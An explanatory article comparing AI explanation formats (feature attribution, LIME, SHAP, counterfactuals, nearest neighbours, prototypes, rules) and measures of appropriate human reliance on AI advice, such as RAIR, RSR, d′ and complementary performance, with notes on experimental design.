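# Comparing Example, Counterfactual and Feature-Attribution Explanations for Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice

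## Explanation formats and appropriate reliance

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist may read a scan alongside a model's suggested diagnosis, or a loan officer may see a predicted risk of default. The model is often a classifier, a program that learns from past cases with known outcomes (the training data) to sort new cases into classes. The facts about a case that the model takes as input are called features.

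Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that AI advice is typically imperfect, so the person has to judge each time whether to follow it. This is hard because wrong advice looks just like correct advice. Designers therefore often add an explanation, hoping that a person who can see what drove a prediction will notice when it is wrong.

Reliance on AI advice is appropriate when the user accepts correct advice or rejects wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. For example, when an email program labels a message as a scam, the user relies on it appropriately if she deletes an actual scam or keeps a real notice from her bank. She over-relies if she deletes the real notice because of the label, and under-relies if she pays the scammer despite it.

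This is one common definition, though *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) warns that the literature does not define the term well. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) say instead that people should follow the system when it is *likely* to be right. The difference matters for single cases. Someone who carries an umbrella because the forecast gives a 90 percent chance of rain has acted reasonably even if the day stays dry, but a count by outcomes would record her as over-relying. Experimenters know the true answer to every case and generally count by outcomes, so a pattern of over-reliance over many cases is better evidence of bad judgement than a single instance, which is poor evidence.

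High accuracy does not establish appropriate reliance either. If an adviser is right 80 percent of the time, a person who accepts all its advice will also be right 80 percent of the time. She never under-relies, but she over-relies on every wrong answer and contributes nothing herself. A person may also agree with right advice only because she had already reached the same answer, an objection that Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, trace to Schemmer and colleagues. Two stricter measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), therefore take account of the person's first answer. A third, discrimination, is the difference between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

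### One profile in six formats

Chen, Liao and colleagues asked people to judge from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In an invented profile of the same kind, Dana is 41 and married, has a bachelor's degree, and works 36 hours a week as an office manager in a private company. The model gives a 0.64 probability that she earns more than $50,000. The person judging her income sees only the prediction, "above $50,000", and one of these explanations.

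| Format | What appears beside the prediction |
|---|---|
| Global feature importance | Education 0.11, age 0.09, occupation 0.08, hours 0.07, marital status 0.07, type of employer 0.02 (the same for everybody) |
| Local feature contribution | Education +0.14, age +0.08, marital status +0.05, occupation +0.03, type of employer −0.01, hours −0.05 |
| Nearest neighbours with true outcomes | An office manager of 42 with the same degree, 38 hours: model predicts above, true income below. An office manager of 40 with the same degree, 36 hours: model predicts above, true income above |
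| Prototype | A typical "above $50,000" profile: age 46, married, bachelor's degree, manager, private company, 45 hours |
| Counterfactual | "If Dana had never married, the model would have predicted below $50,000." |
| Rule | "If age is over 35, education is at least a bachelor's degree and marital status is married, the prediction is above $50,000." |

The first two rows are both feature attribution, a family that covers any explanation that scores features by their influence on the model.

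### How each explanation comes about

Two methods produce most local feature contributions. One is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. For Dana, LIME would generate many altered copies of her profile, run the model on each, and give more weight to the copies that resemble her most. It then fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs by minimising the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the copies z, where f is the model, g is the simple formula, and π is the weight for closeness. A cap on the number of features keeps the formula short enough to read, and its coefficients become the scores. The formula approximates the model only for profiles close to Dana's, and if the model is strongly nonlinear even there, a faithful linear summary may not exist.

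SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a device from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts from the average prediction over everybody, 0.40 in this example, then reveals Dana's features one at a time and credits each with the change it makes to the expected prediction. The order can matter. Suppose that a degree raises the model's output more for someone in mid-career, and that the other features are independent and simply add their own fixed amounts. Revealing education first lifts the output from 0.40 to 0.50, and age then lifts it to 0.62. Revealing age first lifts it only to 0.44, and education then adds 0.18. SHAP averages over all orders:

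- education: (0.10 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.14
- age: (0.12 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.08

Adding the remaining four scores gives 0.40 + 0.14 + 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.03 − 0.01 − 0.05 = 0.64, the model's output. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up feature effects, only the Shapley formula meets three conditions: the scores sum to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when its effect in the model grows. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three, so LIME and SHAP can give different bars for the same person. The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly, because the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature, so software usually estimates them.

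Global feature importance is often calculated by averaging the absolute values of each feature's local contributions across many people. The result describes how the model behaves across the whole population, which may fit a given individual badly. Ribeiro and colleagues note that globally important features may be unimportant locally, and vice versa. For example, occupation ranks third for the model as a whole but barely changes Dana's prediction.

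*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of a loan applicant who was refused on an income of £30,000 and would have received the loan on £45,000. The method finds such a counterfactual by searching for a changed profile x′ that minimises λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term moves the model's output towards the wanted value y′, and the second keeps the new profile close to the original x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. The distance d adds up the changes in all features after dividing each by that feature's typical spread, so that changes in age and working hours are comparable. It also favours changing few features, which keeps the explanation short.

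Which counterfactual is "closest" depends on how distance is measured, and the search can return impossible values. On a law-school data set where race could only be 0 or 1, it first proposed a student with a race of 0.3, and the researchers had to force the variable to a permitted value. A single case also usually has several counterfactuals. For Dana, a different distance function might have produced one with a shorter degree.

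A counterfactual shows which changes to the input would change the decision, and feature scores are not a substitute for this. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show that a feature with a large score may not change the decision, while one with a modest score may be enough to change it. In Dana's profile, age has the second-largest score, but removing all information on age would put the model's output at 0.52 and leave the prediction unchanged. Changing her marital status, which has a smaller score, to "never married" brings the output to 0.49 and flips the prediction.

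Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe two usual ways to produce rules: approximating the complex model with a readable one, such as a small decision tree, or extracting if-then statements from it. Either way, the rule can be inexact, so some people who fit Dana's rule might get the other prediction. People supplied the rules in MYCIN, an older expert system for identifying bacteria. One rule gave a strength of 0.8 to the conclusion that an organism was *Neisseria* if it had a certain stain and shape. That rule contained human knowledge of bacteria, whereas a rule extracted from a trained classifier describes only the pattern in the classifier's outputs.

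Selecting nearest neighbours requires no model. Chen, Liao and colleagues turned each category into a yes-or-no column, computed the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the current profile to every person in the training data, and displayed the two closest. The model supplied only the predictions printed beside them. A prototype is a case that typifies a class, whether or not it resembles Dana. One simple choice is the member of the class with the smallest total distance to all the others. It shows what an "above $50,000" profile tends to look like. The person can see that Dana is five years younger than the prototype and works nine fewer hours, but must decide how much those differences should count.

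### Evidence about the model and evidence about the true answer

Someone reading these explanations usually wants to know whether Dana earns more than $50,000, but most of the explanations describe how the model arrived at its output. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three things: the true mapping from cases to answers, the model's mapping, and the model's errors, which are the cases where the two mappings disagree. LIME scores, SHAP scores and counterfactuals are all computed from the model's mapping alone.

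They use this to prove that an explanation computed from the model alone cannot help a person who has no knowledge of the task and already sees the prediction. It cannot improve her grasp of the true answer or of whether the model has erred, because it is statistically independent of the true answer given the case and the model. Her best policy is to accept every prediction, since each is the model's best guess. Their illustration is an alien who knows no human language and must sort texts by topic. If "basketball" is highlighted, the alien can learn that the model associates this string with sport, but not whether the association is correct.

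Complementary performance, where person and AI together are more accurate than either alone, therefore depends in this setting on what the person knows. Chen, Feng and colleagues name two kinds of useful knowledge: which features should matter, and in which direction each should move the prediction. Dana's counterfactual might prompt a reader to apply the first kind and doubt a prediction that depends on marital status, since employers do not generally pay people for being married. But the reader could be mistaken, because a classifier needs only a correlation, and marriage may go along with higher earnings in the data for reasons such as age or career stage. The counterfactual describes what would change the classifier's output, not whether staying single would have lowered Dana's salary. Fernández-Loría and colleagues state explicitly that a counterfactual need not reveal anything about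 causes outside the system.

The theorem also leaves a gap because it treats the displayed prediction as the best the model can offer, but in practice an explanation can reveal the model's confidence. SHAP bars that start at 0.40 and end at 0.64 show a fairly close call, as does a counterfactual in which one small change flips the result. If the model errs more often on close calls, as a well-calibrated one does, an attentive person learns something about the risk of error from the model alone. This is a fairly indirect way to convey a probability, and it doesn't show which close calls are wrong.

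The theorem's premise does not cover neighbours shown with their true outcomes, because those outcomes come from records of real people. If the model stayed the same but new records showed that most people like Dana earn less than $50,000, her feature scores, counterfactual and rule would not change, but the incomes shown beside her neighbours would. Those incomes are evidence about Dana's likely income, and comparing them with the model's predictions also reveals its errors on similar people. In the table above, the model was wrong about one of the two. Some experiments leave out the true outcomes, which removes this evidence. A prototype can provide a little of the same evidence if the designer picks it from people whose true income was above $50,000, but that evidence concerns the class in general and does not show where the model fails.

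Two neighbours are a small sample. In the income task of Chen, Liao and colleagues, copying the neighbours' true outcomes would have given 63 percent accuracy, while the model was 80.8 percent accurate on cases outside its training data. A person who always followed the neighbours' outcomes over the model's prediction would therefore do worse, on ordinary cases, than one who always accepted the prediction. The outcomes can help people only if they combine them with the prediction and their own knowledge of pay.

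Chen, Feng and colleagues recommend adding information about the model's errors to other explanation formats. For instance, a highlighted word in a hotel review could come with the model's accuracy on reviews where that word was important. Users would then have evidence about whether the prediction is correct, as well as about what influenced it.

People may miss or misread the information that an explanation format provides, or agree with advice merely because it comes with an explanation. Only experiments can show whether they do. For example, Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared global feature importance, local feature contribution, nearest neighbours and counterfactuals with an advice-only condition, in which people saw the prediction without an explanation. Such comparisons need to test whether a format makes people accept more correct advice and less incorrect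 advice, or just more of both.

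## Measuring discrimination between right and wrong advice

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that aimed to measure appropriate reliance. The most common measure, used in 16 of them, was the accuracy of people's final answers. Accuracy matters to anyone affected by the decisions, but it can rise without people's judgement improving.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show this with a formula for tasks that have two possible answers. Suppose that a person cannot tell right advice from wrong advice at all, and accepts a share A of it at random. If the AI is right with probability p, her expected accuracy is

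accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

The first term covers the right advice that she accepts. The second covers the wrong advice that she rejects, because with only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. Suppose the AI is right 70 percent of the time and she is equally likely to accept right and wrong advice. She scores 50 percent if she accepts half the advice and 66 percent if she accepts 90 percent of it, so an explanation that only made her more compliant would seem to have improved her decisions by 16 points. However, she can't expect to score above the AI's own 70 percent this way.

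Two explanations can produce the same accuracy through opposite behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who accept half of this AI's advice at random, and two explanations that each raise their accuracy from 50 to 60 percent. With one explanation, people accept only 30 percent of the advice, all of it correct. With the other, they accept 90 percent, and the 10 percent they reject is all correct advice.

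The rate of agreement with the AI is no better a test. If the AI is right in seven cases out of ten and a person accepts its advice in seven, her accuracy could be 100 percent, if she accepted the seven correct answers, or as low as 40 percent, if the three she rejected were all correct.

Trust questionnaires measure even less directly whether people can tell right advice from wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues describe trust as an attitude to the whole system that develops over time, whereas reliance is what a person does with a recommendation. Someone short of time may follow advice she doesn't trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' trust ratings of the AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18 percent of the variation. Even if the correlation were perfect, an overall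 rating of the system could not show whether a person accepted its right recommendations and rejected its wrong ones.

### First answer, advice, final answer

All of these measures can also attribute to the AI answers people would have reached anyway. The judge-advisor design addresses this by having the participant (the "judge") answer alone, see the advice, and then answer again. Psychologists first used the design to study advice between people, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used some version of it.

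The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The last column of the table gives invented counts for 100 cases in a task with two possible answers.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Counting by outcome | Category in Schemmer and colleagues | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | 11 |
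| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | 7 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | None | 55 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | None | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | None | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | None | 0 |

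In the first two rows, the AI could correct the person's mistake, and she either accepts the correction or keeps her wrong answer. In the next two, the AI could mislead her when she was right, and she either keeps her answer or switches to the wrong one. In the last four, the AI confirms her first answer. Schemmer and colleagues leave these four out for two reasons. If all three answers are the same, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If her final answer is one that neither she nor the AI gave before, it is doubtful whether this counts as relying on either.

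They then calculate two ratios from the first four rows:

- RAIR = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance) = 11 / (11 + 4) = 73%
- RSR = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance) = 8 / (8 + 7) = 53%

So this person follows right advice in 73 percent of the cases where she needs it, and resists wrong advice in 53 percent of the cases where it could mislead her. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses cruder measures alongside RAIR and RSR. Her agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the advice, is 88 percent, but in 70 of those 88 matches she and the AI agreed from the start. Her switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which she moves to the AI's answer, is 18 out of 30, or 60 percent, which combines 11 switches to right answers with 7 to wrong ones.

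RAIR and RSR need to be read together, because a high RSR alone does not show good judgement. In a task with two answers, someone with an RSR of 70 percent and a RAIR of 30 percent switches in 30 percent of disagreements whether the advice is right or wrong, so there is no sign that she can tell the difference. Someone who always switches has a RAIR of 100 percent and an RSR of zero, and someone who never switches has the reverse. In a two-answer task, the two ratios add up to more than 100 percent only if a person switches more readily to right advice than to wrong advice.

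Neither ratio counts the confirmation cases, although explanations could help in some of them. In 15 of the 100 cases above, the person and the AI made the same mistake. An explanation that led her to doubt that shared answer would be valuable, yet neither ratio would change. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that, unlike in this design, many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and that people may anchor on their first answer when they give one. With the same explanation format, people might therefore resist the advice more in the experiment than in an office where it is on the screen from the start.

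### Averaging by case or by participant

There are two ways to calculate RAIR and RSR for a group, and they can give different results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) illustrates this with two participants, two cases and an AI that is right both times. Both participants initially get the first case wrong. Participant A keeps their answer, but Participant B switches to the AI's. Both get the second case right on their own, so it doesn't count. Pooling the cases gives one good switch out of two opportunities, a RAIR of 1/2.

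Suppose B had also got the second case wrong and had again switched to the right advice. A still never switches and B still always does, but the pooled RAIR is now 2/3, because B made more mistakes and therefore has more influence on the result. Averaging the two participants' individual RAIRs gives (0 + 1) / 2 = 1/2 in both scenarios.

Casolin and colleagues conclude that pooling raises RAIR when some participants are weak at the task. This holds in their example only because the weak participant is also the one who switches. If weak participants switched less than others, pooling would lower RAIR. Pooling by case measures how often participants take an opportunity to correct a mistake, while averaging by participant measures how the average person behaves. An experimenter should choose between the two methods before seeing the data.

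Averaging by participant is a problem when someone has no relevant cases, because that person's ratio is undefined. For example, a person whose first answer was right every time the advice was right had no errors for the AI to correct, so her RAIR is 0/0. Casolin and colleagues enter 50 percent for such participants because they take this value to represent neither appropriate nor inappropriate reliance. But the value is still invented, and it pulls group averages towards 50 percent. If eight out of ten participants have an RSR of 90 percent and the other two have an undefined RSR, the group's average becomes 82 percent. If a fifth of the participants in each of two groups have undefined ratios, a true difference of 20 points shrinks to 16. Dropping these participants avoids the distortion, but the average then describes only those who had relevant cases.

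This problem is worse when there are few relevant cases. In Casolin and colleagues' bird-identification experiment, the advice was wrong in five of the twelve cases, so each participant's RSR was based on at most five cases. A participant with only one relevant case can score only 0 or 100 percent. A regression on the individual decisions, with a separate baseline for each participant, uses all the relevant cases without filling in missing ratios.

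### A single measure of discrimination

Explanations often raise RAIR and lower RSR, and it can then be hard to say whether people have become better judges or only more willing to accept advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, offers a measure that separates the two:

d′ = z(acceptance of right advice) − z(acceptance of wrong advice)

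The function z takes a percentage and gives the point that has that percentage of the area under a bell curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(50%) = 0. About 84 percent lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1.

The formula assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less believable to a person. Right advice tends to seem more believable than wrong advice, but both vary, and the theory represents their believability as two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The person accepts any advice whose believability is above some threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves is d′. If an explanation makes her less demanding, the threshold drops and she accepts more advice of both kinds, but d′ stays the same. It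 grows only if right and wrong advice come to seem more different to her.

The difference between the two acceptance rates depends on the threshold as well as on discrimination. Acceptance rates of 65 percent for right advice and 35 percent for wrong advice are 30 points apart, and rates of 95 and 81 percent are only 14 points apart, but d′ is about 0.77 in both cases. The gap is smaller in the second pair because acceptance of right advice is already close to 100 percent.

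Here is an invented experiment with a two-answer task, an advice-only condition and two explanation formats.

| Condition | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | Accuracy if the AI is right 60% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Format A | 82% | 55% | 0.79 | 67.2% | 76.5% |
| Format B | 78% | 35% | 1.16 | 72.8% | 76.1% |

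For the advice-only condition, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(40%) is −0.253, so d′ is 0.524 + 0.253, or about 0.78. Accuracy is the share of all advice that is right and accepted plus the share that is wrong and rejected. For format A and the weaker AI, accuracy is 0.60 × 0.82 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.672.

Format A raises acceptance of right advice by 12 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 15, and d′ hardly changes, so people have only become more willing to accept the AI's advice. Format B raises acceptance of right advice by 8 points and lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 5, so people have become better at telling right advice from wrong.

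With the weaker AI, ranking the formats by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by d′. With the stronger AI, format A has slightly higher accuracy than B, although it hasn't improved anyone's judgement, because 85 percent of the advice is right and accepting more of it raises accuracy. Someone who cares only about accuracy would need neither format, since accepting all the advice would give 85 percent.

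A d′ above zero in one condition doesn't show that people evaluated the advice. Suppose someone never looks at the advice and is right 70 percent of the time, whether or not the AI is right. In a two-answer task, her answers will match 70 percent of the right advice and 30 percent of the wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 1.05 from her skill at the task alone. Random assignment should make skill roughly equal across conditions, so the difference in d′ between an explanation condition and the advice-only condition is more informative than the d′ of either one.

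Even then, a format could raise d′ by leading people to ignore the AI and rely on their own skill. With a judge-advisor design, we can rule this out by counting only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. In a two-answer task, the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice are then RAIR and 1 − RSR, so d′ = z(RAIR) + z(RSR). People who ignore the advice or switch at random no longer get credit. For the 100 cases in the earlier table, this d′ is about 0.71.

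A rate of 0 or 100 percent makes z infinite, and participants who see only a few wrong recommendations often accept all or none of them. A common remedy is to add half a case to the number accepted and one case to the total, so that eight out of eight becomes 8.5 out of 9, or 94 percent. The correction matters most when there are few cases, so experimenters should report which correction they used.

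### Complementary performance

Some researchers use complementary performance as their standard for success, meaning that people with the AI do better than either people or the AI alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) argued for this standard in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* after reviewing earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to help. Explanations had brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI alone was still more accurate. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, people with the AI 74.6 percent, and the AI alone 87.0 percent. When the AI is so much more accurate than people, it is hard for them to do better than they would by blindly following it.

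Bansal and colleagues therefore selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged the sentiment of beer or book reviews, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The teams achieved complementary performance on all three tasks in every condition, including the one that showed only the AI's prediction and confidence. Explanations brought no significant further gain. They tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, which is the pattern of format A.

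Complementary performance requires some discrimination, since people who accept advice at random cannot expect to beat the AI, as the formula at the start of this section implies. But none of that discrimination has to come from the explanation. Casolin and colleagues also found complementary performance in all their conditions, including the one that gave advice without an explanation.

A format can bring a team to complementary performance by changing only how often people accept advice. Suppose the people in the invented experiment are right 66.5 percent of the time on their own and work with the weaker AI, which is right 60 percent of the time. In the advice-only condition they reach 66.0 percent, just short of complementary performance. With format A they reach 67.2 percent and achieve it, although d′ is practically the same. With the stronger AI, format B misses complementary performance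 by almost nine points despite a large improvement in discrimination. Complementary performance is therefore a poor definition of appropriate reliance, although Schemmer and colleagues use it as one.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to see how much a successful team is still losing, and why. For example, in the 100 cases in the earlier table, the person and the AI were each right in 70 cases alone and in 74 together, which is complementary performance. But somebody who always knew which of the two to follow would have been right in 85, since at least one of them was right in that many cases. The team therefore gained 4 of the 15 additional correct answers available.

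Guo and colleagues explain the missing 11 points by comparing the person with an ideal judge who must accept the AI's answer equally often. The person accepted it in 18 of the 30 disagreements, so the ideal judge would accept all 15 pieces of right advice and 3 pieces of wrong advice, for a total of 82 right answers. The person therefore lost 3 points (85 − 82) by accepting the AI's answer too often and 8 points (82 − 74) by accepting it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these the reliance loss and the discrimination loss, and divide each by the 15 available points, which gives 20 and 53 percent.

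Guo and colleagues applied this method to the LSAT task of Bansal and colleagues. Participants accepted the AI's answers somewhat too often in every condition, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, which came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. The main analysis probably exaggerates the discrimination loss because its ideal judge in effect knows the outcome of every case in the data, which no real person could. Guo and colleagues say their conclusions held when they repeated the calculation with a less well-informed judge. If they are right, an explanation that only made people more sceptical of the AI would have helped very little on this task.

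### The test to demand

A study claiming that an explanation format helps people judge advice needs to test for an interaction between the format and the correctness of the advice, meaning that the format's effect on acceptance depends on whether the advice is right. The format should increase acceptance of right advice relative to wrong advice.

A regression can test this directly. For each decision, let Right be 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let Format be 1 if the person saw the explanation and 0 if she saw only the advice. The model is

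z(probability of accepting) = a + b × Right + c × Format + e × Right × Format

Here b is d′ in the advice-only condition, c is how much the format changes acceptance of wrong advice, and e is how much it changes d′. In the invented experiment, e is about 0.01 for format A and 0.38 for format B. Many researchers instead use logistic regression, which replaces z with the log odds, but e still measures the change in discrimination.

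To show that a format helps people tell right advice from wrong, a study has to test whether the format changes acceptance of the two by different amounts. A statistically significant change in only one of them isn't enough. (A result is significant, by the usual convention, if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time.) Suppose a format raises acceptance of right advice by 9 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 5, each with a standard error of 4 points. Only the first change is significant, so the format seems to raise acceptance only of right advice. But the difference between the changes is 4 points, with a standard error of almost 6 if the estimates are independent, so it could easily be chance. Schemmer and colleagues drew this kind of inference in their hotel-review experiment, where RAIR rose significantly and RSR fell by an amount that was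 not significant.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested discrimination directly by comparing how natural-language explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong AI advice. The effect did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.387), but the interaction estimate was 0.143 with a standard error of 0.165, so a modest difference in either direction remains possible. Adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one way of presenting the advice and by 3.8 points with another. However, participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7 percent of cases with explanations, compared with 40.0 percent without them. The researchers therefore warn against reading the gain in appropriate reliance as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

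## Setting up a fair comparison

Even a correct interaction test misleads if the groups differ in more than the explanation format. Most such differences come from a few design choices, and many are visible in the published numbers.

### Control groups

An experiment on explanation formats needs two baselines. A no-AI condition measures how well people do the task alone, which researchers need to know to claim complementary performance. An advice-only condition measures the effect of the AI's prediction without an explanation.

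Suppose the AI is wrong about every case in a set, and people working alone get 55 percent of the cases right. With the AI's advice and feature scores, people get only 40 percent right, so the feature scores seem to cause over-reliance. But if people who see only the AI's prediction also get 40 percent right, the advice caused the whole drop and the scores had no effect. When a study has no advice-only condition, every explanation format tends to look helpful where the AI is right and harmful where it is wrong, because advice has that effect with or without an explanation.

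Chen, Liao and colleagues had a no-AI condition but no advice-only condition. Their comparisons of each format with no AI therefore cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. Their comparison of feature scores with neighbours does not have this problem, because people saw the prediction with both.

In a judge-advisor design, everyone first answers alone, which gives every condition a no-AI baseline. Researchers can also use these first answers to check whether random assignment produced similarly skilled groups. It did in the study by Casolin and colleagues, where the accuracy of first answers ranged only from 57.8 to 61.4 percent across the four groups.

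The control group should take part at the same time as the others. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out. The groups that saw highlighted features or no explanation took part in a first round, with advice scripted by the researchers. The groups that saw bar charts or written explanations took part in a later round, with advice from a trained model. Any difference between written explanations and no explanation could therefore come partly from the different source of advice.

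When a new interface changes several things at once, adding them one at a time helps separate their effects. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) did this in a fact-checking task. One group saw only the AI's final advice, a second also got "global transparency" about the decision workflow, a third also worked through the task in several steps, and a fourth also marked how useful the documents were. If the third group does better than the second, the improvement comes from the steps, since both groups had the information about the workflow.

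### Answering before or after the advice

Spillner and colleagues distinguish a one-step workflow, in which people see the advice together with the case, from a two-step workflow, in which they answer before seeing the advice, as in the judge-advisor design. The one-step workflow is closer to most real software. Experimenters need the two-step workflow to calculate RAIR and RSR, though it may change the behaviour they are trying to measure.

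Spillner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the workflow affects reliance. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that people were less likely to agree with an AI in the two-step workflow. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that designs that make people think first, including a two-step workflow, reduced over-reliance more than a simple explanation did, although people liked these designs less. Comparing neighbours from a two-step experiment with feature scores from a one-step experiment is therefore unsafe, because the workflow alone could produce the difference.

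Spillner and colleagues collected data with both workflows but analysed only the 283 people in the two-step groups. The longer people spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to give it up. This may mean that people become attached to an answer they have worked on. If so, the two-step workflow would increase under-reliance as well as reduce over-reliance. Across the two-step groups, people switched in 48 percent of disagreements when the AI was right and 34 percent when it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.36. To test whether the workflow affects the comparison, an experimenter can randomly assign people to one workflow or the other and check whether the explanation formats rank the same way in both.

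The two-step workflow also affects which explanations people read. In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the incorrect answer, and 87 percent of participants missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, and people generally spent only about half as long on advice that agreed with them as on advice that didn't. This suggests that people skip explanations of advice they already accept, so an explanation in any format is unlikely to expose a mistake that the person and the AI share.

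*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) made participants pick out the features the AI had highlighted before they gave a final answer. If a study with this check finds no effect, inattention is unlikely to be the reason. But the check probably also makes people read more carefully than they would at work, so a benefit found this way might not appear outside the experiment.

As a compromise, Chen, Liao and colleagues had participants judge 16 cases alone and then judge the same 16 again, in a new order, with the AI. Participants often didn't notice the repetition, so they were probably less committed to their first answers. But the delay leaves more room for random changes of mind. In a two-answer task, someone who answers one case in five differently on a second look will appear to follow the AI in 20 percent of disagreements. Researchers can check for this by looking at cases where the AI agreed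 with the first answer, since people have little reason to change their answers there. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, where the second answer came straight after the first, such changes happened in only 0.68 percent of cases.

### The same people or different people

Chen, Liao and colleagues showed every participant both feature scores and nearest-neighbour examples. This within-person design keeps differences in skill between participants out of the comparison, which matters with only 26 people. But seeing one format can affect how people respond to the next. Someone who has just seen examples that reveal the model's mistakes may still be suspicious when they get feature scores, which would make the scores look better at preventing over-reliance than they are.

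Chen, Liao and colleagues randomised the order of the two formats, which spreads any carry-over across both but doesn't remove it. If carry-over is a problem, a format's effect will depend on whether people saw it first or second, and the safest estimate uses only the first format each person saw. The no-AI phase always came before both formats, so any benefit of practice would make the AI look more helpful than it was, although participants got no feedback during that phase.

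Casolin and colleagues put each participant in a single condition, so that a preference for one format could not affect their effort with another. This between-person design avoids carry-over but needs more people, because differences in skill between participants add noise to the comparison.

The cases in a study are a sample, just as the participants are. Casolin and colleagues showed every participant the same images, including the same five with wrong advice. If the neighbours for one of those five happened to make the error obvious, that would affect a fifth of the evidence on over-reliance, and recruiting more people would not help. It is better to draw wrong advice from a large set of cases, as Chen, Liao and colleagues did, and to give each case its own baseline in the regression.

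### How often the advice is wrong

A good model makes few mistakes, so a realistic sample of its advice provides little evidence about over-reliance. Experimenters therefore usually include extra errors. The income model used by Chen, Liao and colleagues was right on 80.8 percent of new cases, but they showed each participant 10 right predictions and 6 wrong ones, an accuracy of 62.5 percent.

This changes what sensible behaviour looks like. Take a person who is right 60 percent of the time on her own in a two-answer task, and assume that her mistakes are independent of the AI's. When she disagrees with an AI that is right 80.8 percent of the time, the AI is the one that is right in 74 percent of cases:

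(0.808 × 0.4) / (0.808 × 0.4 + 0.192 × 0.6) = 0.74

At 62.5 percent accuracy, the figure is only 53 percent. An explanation that made her stick to her own answers would barely lower her accuracy in the experiment but would lower it considerably in real use. Studies should therefore report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, so that readers can recalculate accuracy for the model's true error rate. The recalculation is only approximate, because people who notice frequent errors may become more sceptical of all the advice. In that case, acceptance would fall over the course of the experiment.

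Another way to get more errors is to use a less accurate model. Chen, Liao and colleagues decided against this because a poor model's errors and explanations would not be realistic for a deployed system. Simple models were over 95 percent accurate on the task Spillner and colleagues used, so in their first round they scripted the advice to be right in 11 of 15 cases and then created feature scores to fit it. Because these scores do not come from a model's actual mistakes, they may make wrong advice easier or harder to recognize than real scores would.

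### Matching the information

Chen, Liao and colleagues showed each neighbour with its true outcome and the model's prediction, so that people could see where the model had gone wrong. Casolin and colleagues left out both labels because feature scores contain neither. To check that the formats were otherwise comparable, they ran SHAP on a bird image and its two neighbours, and it highlighted similar features in all three. They argue that the highlighted image and the neighbours therefore convey roughly the same information about how the model classified the bird.

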